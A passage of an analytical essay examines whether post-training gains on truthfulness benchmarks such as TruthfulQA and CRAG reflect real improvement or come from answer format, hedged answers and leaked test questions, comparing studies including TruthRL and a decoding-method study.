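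Another problem is that the option number and the text in a model's answer can disagree, as in one sample answer in the paper. The question is whether more people are alive today or have died in the past. The model wrote the number of the first option, which correctly states that the dead are more numerous, but then wrote that the living outnumber the dead. It is hard to tell whether the model chose the true answer and copied the wrong text, or chose the false answer and gave the wrong number.

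The order of the options may also affect scores. If Li and colleagues kept the released order, which puts the true answer first, fine-tuning that weakened a model's preference for the first option would lower its score without making it less truthful.

Two other results in the study suggest that the models' answering habits influenced their scores. After training, the models agreed with more than 80% of a set of stereotyped statements, up from less than 40%, and scored higher on a test of recognising immoral actions. Both tests required a choice between "Yes" and "No". "Yes" was always the biased answer on the stereotype test and always the correct answer on the ethics test, where every action was wrong. A greater readiness to answer "Yes" would therefore produce both changes, even if the models' grasp of ethics hadn't improved. Li and colleagues suggest a similar cause for the first result,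 that training on helpful responses makes a model more likely to agree with its user.

Weak evidence suggests that familiarity with the format doesn't fully explain the gains. Li and colleagues estimated how much each training example contributed to the changes by calculating how the model's loss would respond if that example had more weight. For the supervised stage of Pythia 6.9B, a small number of examples accounted for most of the effect on truthfulness. A general shift towards conversational answers would more likely come from many examples. However, these estimates rely on several approximations. The researchers also divided every contribution by the largest one, so a single extreme value would make the rest look small.

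The fall could also be real. The dataset rewards responses that people like, and nobody designed it to reward accuracy. Cloze scores for the same models would help show whether it is, because they don't depend on copying an option or on its position in the list.

### Rewarding a model for declining

Researchers can also control for format by training copies of one model on the same questions in different ways. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They trained each copy on CRAG, a set of factual questions, then tested it on CRAG and three other question sets. Their truthfulness score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so declining to answer counts as zero.

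TruthRL is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The researchers compared it with supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers and with R-Tuning, which is the same except that the target is "I don't know" for questions where none of 256 sampled answers was right. They also ran TruthRL with a two-valued reward, which gives −1 for declining as well as for a wrong answer. These are the averages for Llama over the four tests, without documents in the prompt. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

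| Training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Truthfulness score | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −20.9 | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −50.3 | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% | 25% |
| R-Tuning | −13.6 | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Reinforcement learning, two-valued reward | −26.7 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
| TruthRL | 10.5 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

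TruthRL leads supervised fine-tuning by 61 points, although both copies started from the same model and trained on the same questions. Format may still explain part of this lead, because supervised fine-tuning seems to have harmed the way the model answers. It lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 83.0% to 16.3%, probably because the model had trained on bare answers and stopped working through problems before answering.

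The two-valued reward is a better control. Both copies were trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm on the same questions, and only the reward for declining differed. If a model produces one false answer and one "I don't know" to the same question, the two-valued reward gives both the same score, so the model learns nothing from the comparison, while TruthRL's reward scores declining higher. This change alone accounts for a 37-point difference in the truthfulness score, which the layout of the questions can't explain.

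The difference comes from TruthRL's better choice of when to answer. It answered 31.0% of the questions correctly, slightly fewer than the untrained model and nearly 6 points fewer than the model with the two-valued reward. If the two-valued model had declined 48.5% of the questions at random, it would have got about 19% right and 33% wrong, for a score of about −14. TruthRL mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, which is a real improvement in truthfulness under any definition that values admitting ignorance.

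The two copies still differ in one kind of format familiarity. TruthRL's reward for an answer is exactly what the answer adds to the truthfulness score, so the TruthRL copy practised under the test's scoring rule. The two-valued copy practised under a rule that scored a wrong guess no worse than "I don't know". A user who wanted a best guess to every question would prefer the two-valued copy. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to decline selectively, but also how much of a lead can come from knowing how the test scores "I don't know".

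With retrieved documents in the prompt, TruthRL raises the share of right answers from 37.7% to 44.4%, and the two-valued reward raises it to 52.2%. On CRAG questions that ask the model to compare two things, which tend to provoke made-up answers, TruthRL got 68.9% right, while the untrained model got 49.5%. TruthRL declined only 4 points more often, so wrong answers were replaced mostly by right ones. The percentages are consistent with a set of only about a hundred questions. Wei and colleagues also give no result on these questions for the two-valued reward, so practice with such questions may account for some of the improvement.

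Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct were already assistants before this extra stage of training. The results therefore can't show how much of the gain from a base model to its chat version comes from familiarity with the test format.

### Hedged answers

If declining to answer counted as true, as in TruthfulQA, TruthRL would raise the Llama model's average score from 46.9% to 79.5%, even though the model gave slightly fewer correct answers.

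The same thing can happen without any training. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested methods that change how a program picks words from a model's probabilities and leave the model's weights alone. These are two of the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct on 100 TruthfulQA questions:

| Method | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token each time | 66% | 69% | 59% |
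| Contrastive decoding | 93% | 61% | 57% |

With contrastive decoding, the truth score rose by 27 points, while the share of answers that were both true and informative fell by 2. The share that were true but uninformative (the first column minus the last) rose from 7% to 36%, which more than accounts for the higher truth score. No method in the main comparison beat sampling with slightly more randomness, which gave 61% on the combined score, though differences of a few points mean little with 100 questions.

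When a paper reports only the truth score, hedging could therefore explain the entire gain. It can't easily explain the gains Chen and colleagues measured, because they required answers to be informative as well as true. An automatic judge may sometimes rate a vague answer as informative, but it would have to do so on at least a third of the questions to produce gains of that size.

### Leaked test questions

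Some of the gains may come from the TruthfulQA data that Hugging Face reported in instruction-tuning sets. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also cite Li and Flanigan, who found small amounts of benchmark-specific data in the public tuning sets for Alpaca and Vicuna. Only the post-trained models learn from these sets, so leaks there raise their scores but not those of their base models.

Memorised answers alone would need a very large leak to explain the gains. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the test and would score *s* on the rest, then

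score = m + (1 − m) · s

Llama 2 7B would have to memorise about 52% of the questions to go from 34% to 68% in this way. The 13-billion-parameter model would have to memorise 62%, so a few leaked examples wouldn't be enough to explain either model's gain.

But leaked questions can also improve a model's answers to questions that didn't leak. With the new output layer, Chen and colleagues saw scores rise by 25 to 32 points on questions outside the 717 used in training. Some of that rise must come from learning how to answer this kind of question. They don't describe keeping whole categories out of training, so some test questions may also have closely resembled the training questions. A few hundred TruthfulQA questions in a chat model's tuning set might have a similar effect.

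Similarly, according to a footnote in *Truth Forest* (2023), Bai and colleagues found that RLHF improved TruthfulQA scores less than a prompt with 50 TruthfulQA-style examples did. If so, familiarity with the test format can raise scores more than RLHF does.

Equalizing the models by training both on new questions about misconceptions should cancel an advantage from having practised such questions. But it would leave memorised answers in place, and the remaining lead could look like better knowledge. Test questions written after the models' training data was collected would remove the memorisation problem.

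### Ranking the evidence

These comparisons control for format to very different degrees. The table ranks them from the best control to the worst.

| Comparison | How well it controls for format | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| TruthRL against the same training with a two-valued reward | Same starting model, questions and algorithm | TruthRL trained on the test's scoring rule |
| Post-trained model against base model with new output layer | Base model practised on questions from the same test | Practice also taught truthful answers |
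| Post-trained model against base model fine-tuned on LIMA | Base model practised giving general answers | Practice matched the test poorly |
| TruthRL against supervised fine-tuning | Same starting model and questions | Supervised training harmed how the model answers |
| Models before and after preference training, in Li and colleagues' study | None | No count of usable answers after training |
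| Base and post-trained models as released | None | Format, hedging and leaks can all contribute |

The comparison at the top has the best control but starts from instruct models. The two experiments with prepared base models are more useful for judging a post-trained model's lead over its own base model. They suggest that familiarity with the format probably explains some of the gain in the models tested, but not all of it. Fine-tuning on 1,000 general examples removed about a third of the gain in the three models it didn't damage, and even practice on TruthfulQA questions left an average gap of about 9 points. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the heavier post-training of later models could change both figures.

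The last two rows of the table show a rise of 34 to 48 points in Llama 2's score and the fall of about a quarter that Li and colleagues found. Both rows compare models that differ in their familiarity with the test format, so if that is a reason to dismiss the rise, it is also a reason to doubt the fall.
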